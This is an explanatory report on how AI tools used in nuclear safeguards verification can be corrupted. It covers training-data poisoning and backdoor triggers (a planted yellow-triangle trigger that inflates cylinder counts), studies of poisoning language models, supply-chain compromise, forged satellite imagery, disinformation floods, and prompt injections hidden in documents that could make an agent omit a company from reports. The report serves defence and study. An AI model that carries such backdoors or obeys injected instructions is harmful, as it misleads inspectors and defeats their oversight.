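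The Fourier detector also offers little protection against a physical disguise. It looks for traces of altered pixels, but a tyre on a wing or a cover over a cylinder is a real object that the camera records like any other.

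## How can a model be corrupted before it is put to use?

An attacker who corrupts a model while it is still being built may only have to succeed once, whereas an evasion attack has to work on every frame the attacker wants the model to misread. An image model learns what a cylinder looks like from labelled examples, not from a written rule. Training adjusts the model's weights until its answers fit those examples, so anyone who controls some of the examples can influence what the model learns, even without access to the computer that later runs it.

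### A cylinder counter with a hidden flaw

Suppose an inspectorate has 10,000 labelled photographs of storage yards and wants to train a model to count uranium hexafluoride cylinders. An attacker with access to the labels could change a fifth of the counts at random. The model would become less accurate overall, and developers who compared its answers with reliable counts would notice.

Targeted poisoning is more selective. The attacker could relabel pictures of 30-inch cylinders, the type that carries enriched uranium, as propane tanks. The model would then tend to miss that type everywhere but count the larger cylinders correctly.

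To plant a backdoor, the attacker picks a trigger, such as a yellow triangle on a wall, adds it to 100 of the 10,000 training pictures, and raises the count in each of their labels by two. The other 9,900 pictures have no triangle and keep their correct labels. The weights that best fit all the pictures therefore make the model count normally but add two whenever a triangle appears. A host could later remove two cylinders and hang up a triangle, and the model would still report the declared total. The camera's signature would not reveal the removal, because the picture itself would be genuine.

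Developers normally test a model on pictures they kept out of training. If none of these shows a triangle, the model passes. If the developers drew the test pictures at random from the corrupted collection, about 1% have both the triangle and a false label, and the model's wrong answers on those pictures match the labels and count as correct.

The trigger can also be less conspicuous. The final report of a programme at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, describes attacks that use something already in the scene, such as a red car (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*). The attacker mislabels some pictures that contain the object but doesn't edit any image. In "clean-label" attacks, no individual training example looks suspicious.

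### What an accuracy score can hide

Targeted poisoning needs no trigger to get past an accuracy test if the affected class is rare, because overall accuracy weights each class by how common it is. If a class makes up a share *β* of the test cases and the model used to get a fraction *a* of them right, misclassifying all of them lowers overall accuracy by *β* × *a*, which is at most *β*.

In the earlier example of 10,000 cases with 100 violations, the uncorrupted tool classifies 9,495 cases correctly, or 94.95%. If poisoning made it miss every violation, it would still classify 9,405 correctly, or 94.05%. A developer could easily attribute a difference of less than one percentage point to chance.

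*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) tested this idea on traffic noise, using about 9,600 recordings of single vehicles at junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84% of the recordings and trucks less than 3%. Dahme turned each recording into a spectrogram, which shows how its frequencies change over time, and trained a small neural network to recognise six types of vehicle. The network was 87.6% accurate. Dahme then relabelled some of the trucks in the training data as cars and retrained the network, using three random starting points for each level of poisoning.

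| Truck labels changed | Share of all recordings | Overall accuracy | Trucks misread as cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 1% | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 2% | 86.4% | 95.7% |

The 0.5% figure understates the attack, because the training set held about 182 trucks and the 48 false labels affected about 26% of them. Dahme also tried a backdoor, using a white square in the corner of each poisoned spectrogram as the trigger. The model misread 94.87% of trucks both with and without the square, so the false labels alone caused the errors.

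Some details of the experiment are inconsistent. The 2% test supposedly changed 192 truck labels, more than the number of trucks in the training set. If the original network recognised most trucks, missing nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, but the reported accuracy stayed the same when 48 labels were changed. The original network's accuracy for each type of vehicle might explain this, but Dahme doesn't give it. The percentages are also consistent with a test set of only 39 trucks. The argument about rare classes is sound whatever the explanation, but the claim that 48 labels are enough needs to be tested again.

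The experiment is analogous to verification in that explosions are rare among the events a seismic network records, as trucks were among the cars, but no one has shown that the same attack works on a seismic model. An inspectorate could also catch the attack easily by scoring each class separately, provided it had enough test examples of the rare class. If a tool catches all 20 violations in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Separate scores don't reveal a working backdoor, because the model handles every class correctly until the trigger appears.

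### Why verification is exposed

Developers of verification tools have few real violations to learn from, and ordinary pictures of nuclear sites are scarce too. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) collected satellite pictures of nuclear power plants from around the world and, after removing blurred and poor images, had 202 pictures of 185 plants. Power plants are large and their locations are public, so usable pictures of enrichment or reprocessing plants must be much rarer.

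In a set this small, each label has a lot of influence, since one false label in 202 is 0.5% of the data. If the software also propagates labels, as Euratom's does, one false label can spread to other data.

The host supplies some of the data by operating the facility, so it could influence a surveillance model without altering any files. For example, while Sandia's algorithm for spotting unusual activity was learning from the footage, the host could move a cask along an unusual route every week and give an innocent explanation each time. The algorithm might then learn to ignore that movement, even though the footage had valid signatures and correct labels. No public experiment has tested this on a safeguards tool.

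When developers lack real pictures, they can use synthetic ones, such as the computer-generated Limbo set described earlier. In *Objects of violence* (2020), human rights investigators Kermode, Akturk and colleagues trained programs on a mixture of photographs and rendered images to find munitions in public videos. Synthetic images also help when the real pictures are secret. In *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026), a model for inspecting computer chips learned more from 5,000 synthetic images than another did from 350 real ones, and the synthetic images didn't reproduce any company's confidential layout.

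When a model is trained on synthetic images, the host state does not supply the training data, but the inspectorate has to trust whoever made the image generator. *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024) describes images made for a verification exercise and notes that they depend on their makers' preconceptions and on the existing images of nuclear plants used to train the generator. If someone had tampered with those existing images, the synthetic ones might reproduce the error.

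The other shortcut is to start with a large model that someone else trained on public data and adapt it with a few hundred local pictures. A small inspectorate can't train such a model itself or check the millions of images or documents it was trained on.

### How few documents are enough

Public text is easy to poison in principle, since anyone can publish a web page. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. The paper's team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

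Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion adjustable weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens (words or parts of words). The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the phrase.

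A hundred poisoned documents didn't work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the roughly 260 billion used to train the largest model. Without the trigger, the models produced normal text. In smaller experiments, the number of poisoned examples was also the most important factor in making a model switch from English to German or obey harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

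Anthropic cautions that the main experiment used a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex aims. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data at all. An analyst would notice at once if a model began producing gibberish, so that behaviour would not help a state hide anything. A backdoor that made the model rank documents about a particular company as irrelevant would be more useful, but nobody has published a test of one on a safeguards tool.

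Later experiments suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the task. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion weights, in which the hidden behaviour was unauthorised use of a software tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, regardless of the amount of clean data, and success became common only with about 1,000 or more. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), 90 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 91%. The trigger was the length of the input, so searching the training data for strange phrases would not reveal it.

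### Marks and objects as triggers

How well backdoors work in images is more relevant to surveillance. Reese and colleagues report results from a 2024 competition whose organisers planted 16 backdoors in a widely used image classifier. Each backdoor was meant to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as "bullfrog" for any picture with a smiley face on it.

| Trigger | Examples | Success rate |
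|---|---|---|
| Small patch added to the picture | Smiley face, green star | 92–98% |
| Texture applied to the whole picture | Wood grain, elephant skin | 82–100% |
| Real object in the scene | Fork, potted plant | 18–43% |

A host would probably want to use an ordinary object, such as a potted plant, because nobody would question it, but ordinary objects were the least reliable triggers. In the earlier example, a cask was in view for 12 frames. If each frame were independent, a trigger that works 98% of the time would fool the model in all 12 about 78% of the time. For a trigger that works 43% of the time, the chance would be about 1 in 25,000. Frames from a fixed camera look alike, so the real chance could be much higher. A painted mark would work better, but it would stay in the signed footage, where somebody might later question it.

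Some weaknesses arise without an attacker. Reese and colleagues use the term "natural Trojans" for shortcuts that a model learns by itself, such as associating cows with grass. If inspectors trained a model on footage in which a certain floodlight was always on during cask transfers, the model might rely on the light to recognize a transfer. A host that discovered this could try to hide a transfer by leaving the light off.

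### Along the supply chain

Eggers and Sample (2020) warned about some of these problems in an Idaho National Laboratory report, *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data*. They focused mainly on protecting nuclear sites from theft and sabotage, but also considered future systems that would combine readings from scales, flowmeters, cameras and radiation monitors to detect missing material. A corrupted system could fail to detect a loss. They listed the supply chain as one of five ways into a nuclear facility's computers, along with wired networks, wireless networks, portable media and insiders. They thought simpler attacks were much more likely at the time, but expected attacks on AI to become more common over the next three to ten years. The main standards organisations had not yet published any cybersecurity standards for AI.

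Security agencies from eight countries, including the NSA and New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), have jointly issued *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, dated 13 March 2026 on the NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* page. The guidance covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services for any organisation that uses AI. It does not specifically address inspectorates.

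The cylinder counter could pass through all of these. Its developers might first download a large vision model from a public website. Reese and colleagues describe a method called BadEncoder, which plants a backdoor in such a model so that the backdoor carries over to the different tools built on it. Kegelmeyer (2018), in *A Brief Survey of Adversarial Concerns in Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, had already warned colleagues at Sandia that backdoors can survive this kind of adaptation. In a review tool like Euratom's, a backdoor in the large model could disable many of the small classifiers at once.

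The downloaded file may also contain ordinary malware that runs as soon as someone opens it. According to NCSC-NZ, research from 2025 found that people were still uploading such files to popular sharing sites without triggering the sites' security checks. The software libraries that developers use to train and run a model carry a similar risk. In 2024, attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it also installed a hidden program that mined cryptocurrency.

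Some large public image datasets are lists of web addresses from which a developer's program downloads the images. Reese and colleagues describe research showing that an attacker can buy an expired address from the list and put different images there.

Someone, perhaps a contractor, must then label the images. Souly and colleagues note that an adversary might infiltrate the contractors who supply data for the later stages of training, though few researchers have studied how practical this would be. In safeguards work, inspectors often label the images themselves because experts are scarce, which slightly reduces the risk.

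Training may take place on a cloud company's computers. According to Reese and colleagues, researchers at the security firm Wiz found flaws in AI services from SAP and Hugging Face that gave them access to customers' private files or models. The Wiz researchers reported the flaws rather than exploiting them. Insiders are a threat wherever the training takes place. An intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged its model training by altering code.

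Finally, the inspectorate will have to update the counter when a camera is replaced or a yard changes. Each update repeats some of these steps, and a model that passed its tests last year may have different weights now.

A dishonest developer is harder to guard against than a dishonest contractor. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested defences against attackers who poison at most 5% of the data, because an outsider has to stay unnoticed. A developer can poison as much of the data as they like, so those tests would do little to reassure a host state that suspects a foreign laboratory of poisoning a model.

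### Has anyone done it?

Sources disagree about whether such attacks have moved beyond research. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", and that they found no coordinated attack when they searched public model collections. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, say that attacks on models' integrity are already happening. Their example is a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who put text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later learned from. They say this let users get around the model's safety rules.

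*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) lists four prominent cases of data poisoning, but not all are attacks by an enemy. One is a 2018 research study on models that calculate doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Another is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted in 2016 through open conversation. The DeepSeek case comes closest to the attacks described here, and one person did it to show that it was possible. No poisoning of a verification tool has become public.

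### Signing and tracing the data

The most straightforward protection is to make later changes to the training data detectable. Dahme proposes calculating a short fingerprint for each recording together with its label, then repeatedly combining the fingerprints in pairs until one represents the whole dataset. The inspectorate signs this last fingerprint. If anyone changes a label afterwards, the recalculated fingerprint no longer matches the signed one and training stops. Dahme recommends a post-quantum signature because a future quantum computer could break older types and let an attacker forge records for a dataset signed years before.

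Cryptographic checks of this kind can't detect data that was false before it was signed, so Dahme goes too far in calling them the only reliable defence against both attacks in the study. One of the attackers Dahme considers is a labelling company. If it delivers false labels, the inspectorate will sign them along with the true ones. NCSC-NZ likewise says that fingerprints and signatures don't reveal changes made before publication. They also can't expose a host that staged the scenes in its own footage.

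A provenance record shows where each picture came from, who labelled it and what anyone changed. It can't prove that a label is correct, but if inspectors discover that a contractor or site was unreliable, they can use the record to find every affected picture and every model trained on those pictures. Tools that record a dataset's whole history are still under development, according to NCSC-NZ.

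### Screening the data

Screening means searching the training data for poisoned examples. One method looks for examples with a low training error. Poisoned examples tend to have one because a backdoor is a simple rule, such as "triangle means add two," which a model often learns faster than the real task. But *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) explains that some clean examples have an equally low error, so no fixed cut-off separates the two groups. The researchers instead train a second model to have a strong backdoor and use it to identify the poisoned examples.

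Other filters remove whatever looks unusual. In verification data, this could throw out the few pictures of real violations along with the poison.

Screening doesn't have to be perfect to help, though. If a backdoor needs about 250 documents and a filter removes 90% of the poisoned ones, the attacker has to plant about 2,500. But the filter has to recognise the particular attack, and a careful attacker will choose examples that look normal.

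The small size of verification datasets makes them easier to check for poisoned pictures. In the cylinder example, 100 of the 10,000 pictures were poisoned, so a reviewer who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The reviewer would have to recount the cylinders in each picture rather than glance at the label. Two experts could check all 202 satellite pictures of nuclear plants. Neither method would find a clean-label attack, a staged scene or a backdoor in the large model that the developers had downloaded.

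### Repairing a suspect model

If the training data are unavailable, an inspectorate can examine the finished model. Reese and colleagues describe two main methods. The first is to search the weights for unusual statistical patterns, which is quick but less effective on large models. The second is to work backwards to find an input that makes the model misbehave, then try to reconstruct the trigger. In the image competition, 92% of survey participants identified a clownfish patch from one such tool's reconstruction, but only 5% recognised the elephant-skin texture.

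Weak backdoors can be harder to find. In one of the programme's tests, where the triggers worked more than 95% of the time, four detectors identified every corrupted language model. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the same detectors' performance varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. In an earlier test with a different type of language model, weaker backdoors made only a small difference to detection.

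A backdoor can be hard to remove even after it has been found. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened their language-switching backdoor only slowly. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned data making up 0.1% of the original training data created a backdoor that survived three later stages of clean training. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

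It is safer to discard the model and train a new one from trusted data. This may take little time for a small classifier if the inspectorate has kept clean, signed pictures and the large model the classifier is built on is sound. If the large model may be corrupted, the inspectorate has to find another one or train a smaller model from scratch. The smaller model may be less accurate because there are so few trusted pictures.

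## How can false public material mislead open-source monitoring?

A sound model with clean training data can still give wrong answers if its input is false. The risk is greatest in open-source monitoring, where analysts look for signs of a violation in satellite images, trade records, scientific papers, procurement notices and social media. An inspectorate controls almost none of this material, and anyone can publish false information that its software may collect.

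### How analysts use public sources

One of the best-known successes of open-source monitoring began with a short Chinese state media video of a military exercise. In *Eyes in the Sky*, Korda (2026) describes how Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists matched features in the video to commercial satellite images and found an unknown missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometres. Inflatable domes, like those used over tennis courts in winter, covered new silos there. The domes kept off the desert weather and hid the work from satellites, but they were easy to recognise. Within a month in 2021, Korda and other researchers used them to find three more fields with room for 320 silos, more than twice as many as Russia operates. US Strategic Command quickly confirmed the discovery.

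The images showed silos under construction but could not show how many would hold missiles. A government might dig more silos than it plans to fill so that an enemy has to guess which ones contain missiles.

Trade records can reveal who is buying equipment for a weapons programme. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes a two-year project by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and C4ADS, a nonprofit research group. The project used bills of lading, which name the sender and recipient of each shipment. Analysts started with companies that governments had already listed for illicit nuclear purchases and identified every foreign firm that traded with them. They then looked for other companies in the same country as the listed ones that bought from those firms. In Pakistan, C4ADS started with 55 listed entities and found 3,080 new entities of concern. During the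 research, the US government added to its export control list at least six of the new entities that C4ADS had rated especially risky.

Doing this by hand took a lot of work, so the project tried two kinds of machine learning. The first finds shipments by listed companies even when their names are misspelled, because it also considers addresses, cargo and trading partners. It found up to twice as many of these shipments as ordinary name screening. In one weekly batch of 6,179 shipments, it flagged 46 for review, and analysts judged two of those to be false alarms.

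The second, an autoencoder, learns to compress ordinary trade records and reconstruct them. When it reconstructs a record badly, the shipment is unusual and may be worth investigating. It produced 50 leads from 4.3 million rows, and the US government later listed at least four companies it had flagged.

Scientific papers show who works on what, and a sudden stop in publication can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Ford (2024), in *Emerging Technologies and the Nuclear Weapons Arena*, expects AI to search for such gaps, along with changes in who works where and with whom. Procurement notices are more direct evidence, since a public tender may show that a laboratory wants specialised pumps or machine tools.

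### What language models and agents add

Language models can process far more of this material than people can. *Learning Global Proliferation Expertise Evolution using AI-Driven Analytics and Public Information* (2023) describes a system that tracked the spread of relevant expertise using four terabytes of data in several languages from nine public streams. *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models* describes a test at Argonne National Laboratory of how well models identify places mentioned in public text. The difficulties included ambiguous place names and misinformation. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, suggest using language models to flag controlled goods, investigate buyers and search transaction records. These are experiments and proposals, whereas the IAEA already uses AI to sort documents.

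In a common method called retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer with references. An agent also chooses its own searches, opens pages, uses other software and decides what to do next. The 2025 IAEA workshop considered agents promising for repetitive tasks, but called for strong safeguards against unauthorised access and manipulated data. With either method, the analyst may read only the model's summary and never see the false material that affected it.

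### Fabricated and altered images

In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, the state-aligned newspaper Tehran Times posted "before" and "after" images of what it said was an American radar in Qatar destroyed by a drone. According to DW's *Fact check* (2026), the "before" image was a Google Earth picture of a US naval base in Bahrain, taken in February 2025, and the "after" image was an AI-generated alteration of it. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reports that a row of parked cars was in the same position in both images. Google's detection tool also found the company's invisible watermark, according to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*.

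But Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images showed damage there, so exposing the fake did not establish what had happened.

Someone who posts a satellite image can alter it first, but an analyst can ask the satellite company for the original, compare the picture with older ones of the same place, or order a new one. Chopra reports that Vantor, an American satellite company, used its own imagery to show that pictures of a burning airport terminal in Niger were fake. A company's logo is weak evidence that an image is authentic. For example, an impostor account on X used the branding of the Chinese firm MizarVision to post false pictures of burning oil facilities in Qatar.

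All of these fakes targeted the public, and none is known to have fooled an inspectorate. Some were careless. One had nonsensical coordinates, and another repeated the same plume of smoke across a refinery. Someone trying to deceive professional analysts would presumably be more careful.

Tests suggest that people would often miss better fakes. In *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models*, evaluators looked at 210 real pictures and 210 from each of three generation methods. They mistook more than half of the pictures from two of the methods for real ones, and called 25% of the real pictures fake. In *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects*, Nguyen, Hoster and colleagues (2024) collected more than 30,000 ratings of images, including synthetic ones of nuclear power plants. They concluded that a generator can produce authentic-looking pictures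 even of such rare sites. Both studies used image generators that are now several years old.

Radar images may also be vulnerable to forgery. *HuiYanEarth-SAR* (2026) describes a model that generates radar images of any place on Earth. Experts mistook about 35% of its images for real ones and 33% of real images for generated ones, but these percentages are very uncertain because only two experts took part and each session contained 12 images. The model cannot yet show fine details such as individual city buildings.

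Professional analysts do better than chance at telling real images from AI-generated ones, at least with photographs of people. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 US intelligence analysts, who had unlimited time to judge each picture. Before any training, they were right 72% of the time, while guessing would have scored about 50%. The study did not include satellite images.

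Detection software does very well on the kinds of fakes it has seen before. *GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, trained five detectors on varied overhead images, then tested them on new images from the same sources and on images from cameras, collections and generators not used in training.

| Detector | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, unfamiliar sources | Unfamiliar real images called fake |
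|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 81% | 18% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 82% | 7% |
| Co-SPY | 95% | 69% | 46% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 79% | 21% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 70% | 32% |

Testing detectors on unfamiliar sources is more realistic, because a forger can choose a new generator and satellite companies keep launching new sensors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming images are fake. DINOv3-sup, the best detector on unfamiliar images, caught 72% of the fakes in testing, so it would catch 72 of these and miss 28. It would also flag 693 genuine images as fake, so about nine in ten of its warnings would be false.

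A state that wants to hide or invent a violation might only need to make a small edit to a real image, such as erasing one building or adding one bomber. Arndt and colleagues tested a program that marks altered pixels. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.95 on the type of edits it had trained on, but only 0.27 on the researchers' more varied collection. Training on that collection raised the score to about 0.80. Objects copied from elsewhere in the same image remained among the hardest edits to find, perhaps because the copied pixels were captured by the same camera in the same light.

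### False records in databases

Trade records begin with a trader's description of a shipment. A customs service compiles them, and a commercial provider may resell them. Arterburn and colleagues warn that traffickers set up front companies and forge documents, and that governments may restrict access to the records or change the details they publish.

A buyer could evade the project's search from known companies by setting up a new front company and using suppliers with no links to listed firms. The autoencoder might still flag the purchases as unusual. But its engineers removed from the training data only the shipments of companies already linked to weapons programmes, so the model might have learned to treat an undiscovered buyer's regular orders as normal.

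A rival could frame an innocent company by inventing records of shipments to it from a listed supplier. The company would then appear among the new entities of concern, although it might attract little attention in a list of 3,080.

No case of a state planting trade records to deceive nonproliferation analysts has become public, but other kinds of records have been falsified. In 2003 the IAEA identified letters about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger as forgeries, partly because one bore the name of a minister who had left office years earlier. In June 2021, public ship-tracking data showed the British destroyer HMS Defender approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed it in port at Odesa. Arterburn and colleagues suggest checking trade records against ships' positions because position data may be harder to manipulate, but the Defender case shows that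 it can be falsified too.

An analyst is most likely to notice a false record by comparing accounts from people with different interests. If an importer's records show a shipment, the exporting country's records should normally show it too. The ship should have called at both ports, and the company should exist at its stated address. C4ADS held more than 800 million shipment records from ten providers. Comparing providers can expose gaps or changes, but not a false entry that all of them bought from the same customs service.

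### Floods of false text

Publishing large amounts of text is cheaper than forging a convincing image. A state that wanted to disguise an enrichment plant as a fertiliser factory could create hundreds of web pages in several languages about the factory's products, staff and sports club. As soon as a search engine listed these pages, a language model that uses search results might summarise them as if they were independent reports. The pages might also end up later in the training data of future models.

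A pro-Russian network of websites known as Pravda published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories from the network. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about 33% of their answers, debunked them in 48%, and gave no useful response in the rest.

Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a paper published later in 2025 by the Harvard Kennedy School. The four chatbots they tested repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%. Different questions may explain much of the gap, since NewsGuard wrote some of its prompts to imitate a user trying to produce propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues also found that the chatbots tended to cite the network when there was little reliable coverage of a subject.

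That is a problem for nonproliferation work, which often involves obscure companies and remote sites. Chatbots can find plenty of good reporting on a famous war, but a new chemical plant in a closed country may have no independent coverage. Both studies tested chatbots from 2025, so their rates may not hold for newer ones.

Website owners control what they publish, while search engines and AI companies decide how prominently it appears. An analyst who opens the sources may notice that the sites all appeared in the same month, repeat the same phrases or never name an original witness. A model's short summary removes most of these clues, and the number of references may make the claim look better supported.

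### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection works because a language model receives both the user's request and the document it has to read as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are commands. If a supplier's catalogue contains an instruction for AI systems to leave the company out of any report on nuclear equipment, an agent might follow it.

In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 scientific papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers, such as to give only positive comments. In some papers, the instructions were in white or tiny text that a human reader would not see. No similar attack on a verification body has become public.

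Tests in 2025 showed that attacks on AI agents could succeed often and that defences could improve quickly. In August, Anthropic reported that attacks on a version of its Claude model that controls a web browser succeeded 23.6% of the time without new defences and 11.2% with them. In November, it reported that an attack program combining several known techniques succeeded about 1% of the time against a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The two tests differed, so the figures measure progress only roughly. In a public competition the same year, participants tried 1.8 million times to get 22 AI agents to break their rules and succeeded more than 60,000 times.

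Even a 1% success rate would matter for an agent that reads thousands of documents. If a state planted instructions in 100 of them and each had an independent 1% chance of working, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one worked. However, these tests measured actions such as leaking data, not leaving a company out of a report. An omission might be harder to detect, since nothing obviously goes wrong.

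Whoever writes the document controls the attack, and for a declaration or technical report that may be the host. A person who opens the document could notice a visible instruction, and hidden text often shows up when software extracts the file's plain text. A log of the agent's actions can show that it changed course after opening a particular page. An analyst who reads only the agent's final report sees neither the instruction nor the log.

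### Deception or a model's own mistake?

A language model can also mislead an analyst when no adversary is involved. It writes by predicting plausible text, so it may describe a paper that does not exist, including its authors and journal. The IAEA workshop summary calls such "hallucinations" an inevitable feature of current generative AI.

In 2025, Jake Linardon and colleagues at Deakin University asked GPT-4o to write six literature reviews on mental health. The model invented 35 of its 176 citations, about 20%. It invented about 6% of the citations on depression, a heavily studied subject, but nearly 30% of those on two less familiar disorders. Newer models that search the web should invent fewer, but the difference between subjects suggests that AI-generated citations on specialised nuclear topics need particular care.

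If an agent reports that a physicist has published a paper on centrifuge rotors, it may have invented the paper, misread a real one, or found a planted fake. Its summary would look the same in each case. Opening the reference usually helps, because a planted paper exists and an invented one doesn't. But an attacker could delete a planted page after the agent read it, making it look like a hallucination. An attacker could also publish a fake under a title that models often invent, so that the invented reference appears real. Security researchers have described a similar attack in which software packages are registered under names that models make up.

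If the system saves a copy of every page the agent reads, the analyst can at least tell whether the source existed at the time. Finding out who created it and why takes ordinary investigation.

### Dismissing true evidence as fake

The same technology helps a state cast doubt on genuine evidence against it. In April 1961 the American ambassador to the UN, Adlai Stevenson, displayed a photograph of an aircraft with Cuban markings, not knowing that the CIA had painted them on. Eighteen months later, he showed the Security Council genuine photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The Soviet ambassador, Valerian Zorin, recalled the earlier picture to cast doubt on the new ones. Stevenson replied by challenging the Soviet Union to let a UN team visit the sites.

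AI makes this defence easier because people now know that convincing fakes take little effort to produce. *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* warns that malicious actors may use doctored images both to stage hoaxes and to "discredit reality". The IAEA has already had to answer suspicions about its software. Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), a machine-generated summary of a UN meeting, reports that Grossi rejected the idea that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform".

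An accused state could exploit faulty detectors by running a genuine image through many of them and publishing only a result that calls it fake. The five detectors in the Oak Ridge test correctly recognised between 54% and 93% of unfamiliar real images. If their errors were independent, at least one of the five would call a given real image fake about 78% of the time. Their errors probably overlap, which would lower that figure, but Co-SPY alone called 46% of the real images fake.

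People also mistake real photographs for fakes. In Kamali and colleagues' experiment, a 30-minute lesson raised the analysts' accuracy on real photographs by about 14 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. Similar lessons in earlier studies had often made people better at spotting fakes but more suspicious of real images.

### Do many sources make deception harder?

Korda's silo discovery supports the view that using several open sources protects against deception. To fake it, a forger would have had to alter a state television video and images from more than one satellite company, then fool US Strategic Command. Likewise, fact-checkers exposed the Tehran Times image quickly because Google had an older picture of the same base. If three independent sources each had a 10% chance of carrying the same false claim, all three would carry it only once in a thousand cases.

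Agreement among sources is weaker evidence if they share an origin, because a single deception can then corrupt all of them. During the Iran war, several major German news outlets published AI-generated images that had reached them through the same supply network. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that an Iranian photographer admitted supplying the network with unlabelled pictures from a platform run by Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Readers who saw the same picture in two respected papers therefore had less confirmation than they thought. A language model that counts each web page as separate confirmation can make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

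Independent sources can also become unavailable when analysts need them most. The same article reports that Planet Labs, which runs the largest fleet of Earth-observation satellites, extended its delay on detailed images of the region from four days to two weeks for security reasons. The longer delay gave fakes more time to spread unchecked. A government with its own satellites could still take its own images, but a small country or research group might have to wait.

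Comparing many sources therefore works best for large, visible objects that several companies can photograph, such as silo fields. It works much less well for a small purchase, a scientist's change of job or work inside a building, where the only public record may come from the state under suspicion. Ford points out that citizens are least able to report violations in closed societies, where their help would be most useful.

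## Why have cyber and arms control experts worked apart?

A host that wanted to hide a fuel transfer could stage a scene, replay old footage and poison a model's training data as parts of one plan. Inspectors, network engineers and machine-learning researchers might each recognise one of these tricks, but they belong to different professions. Official documents show fairly clearly how institutions divide the work, but the reasons are harder to establish. Most of the usual explanations rest on plausible reasoning rather than evidence.

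### Two departments at the IAEA

At least two IAEA departments deal with computer security. The Division of Nuclear Security, in the Department of Nuclear Safety and Security, helps governments protect nuclear sites and materials from thieves, saboteurs and hackers. Its director presented the IAEA's guide advising states on computer security for nuclear security. In May 2026 the division was recruiting an officer to lead development of such guidance, according to the IAEA's *Information and Computer Security Officer (Technical Lead)(P4)* (2026).

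The Department of Safeguards, which receives the surveillance images and declarations, looks after its own data. The IAEA's web page *Department of Safeguards* describes an office inside the department that develops and maintains its information systems. According to a job notice on UNjobnet, the head of that office is responsible for the systems' security. The department also advertised for a security engineer in WeAreDevelopers' *Systems Security Engineer (SGTS)(P3)* (2026). The IAEA's *Organizational Chart* for the end of 2022 and its chart for 2016 both place the two departments side by side under the director general.

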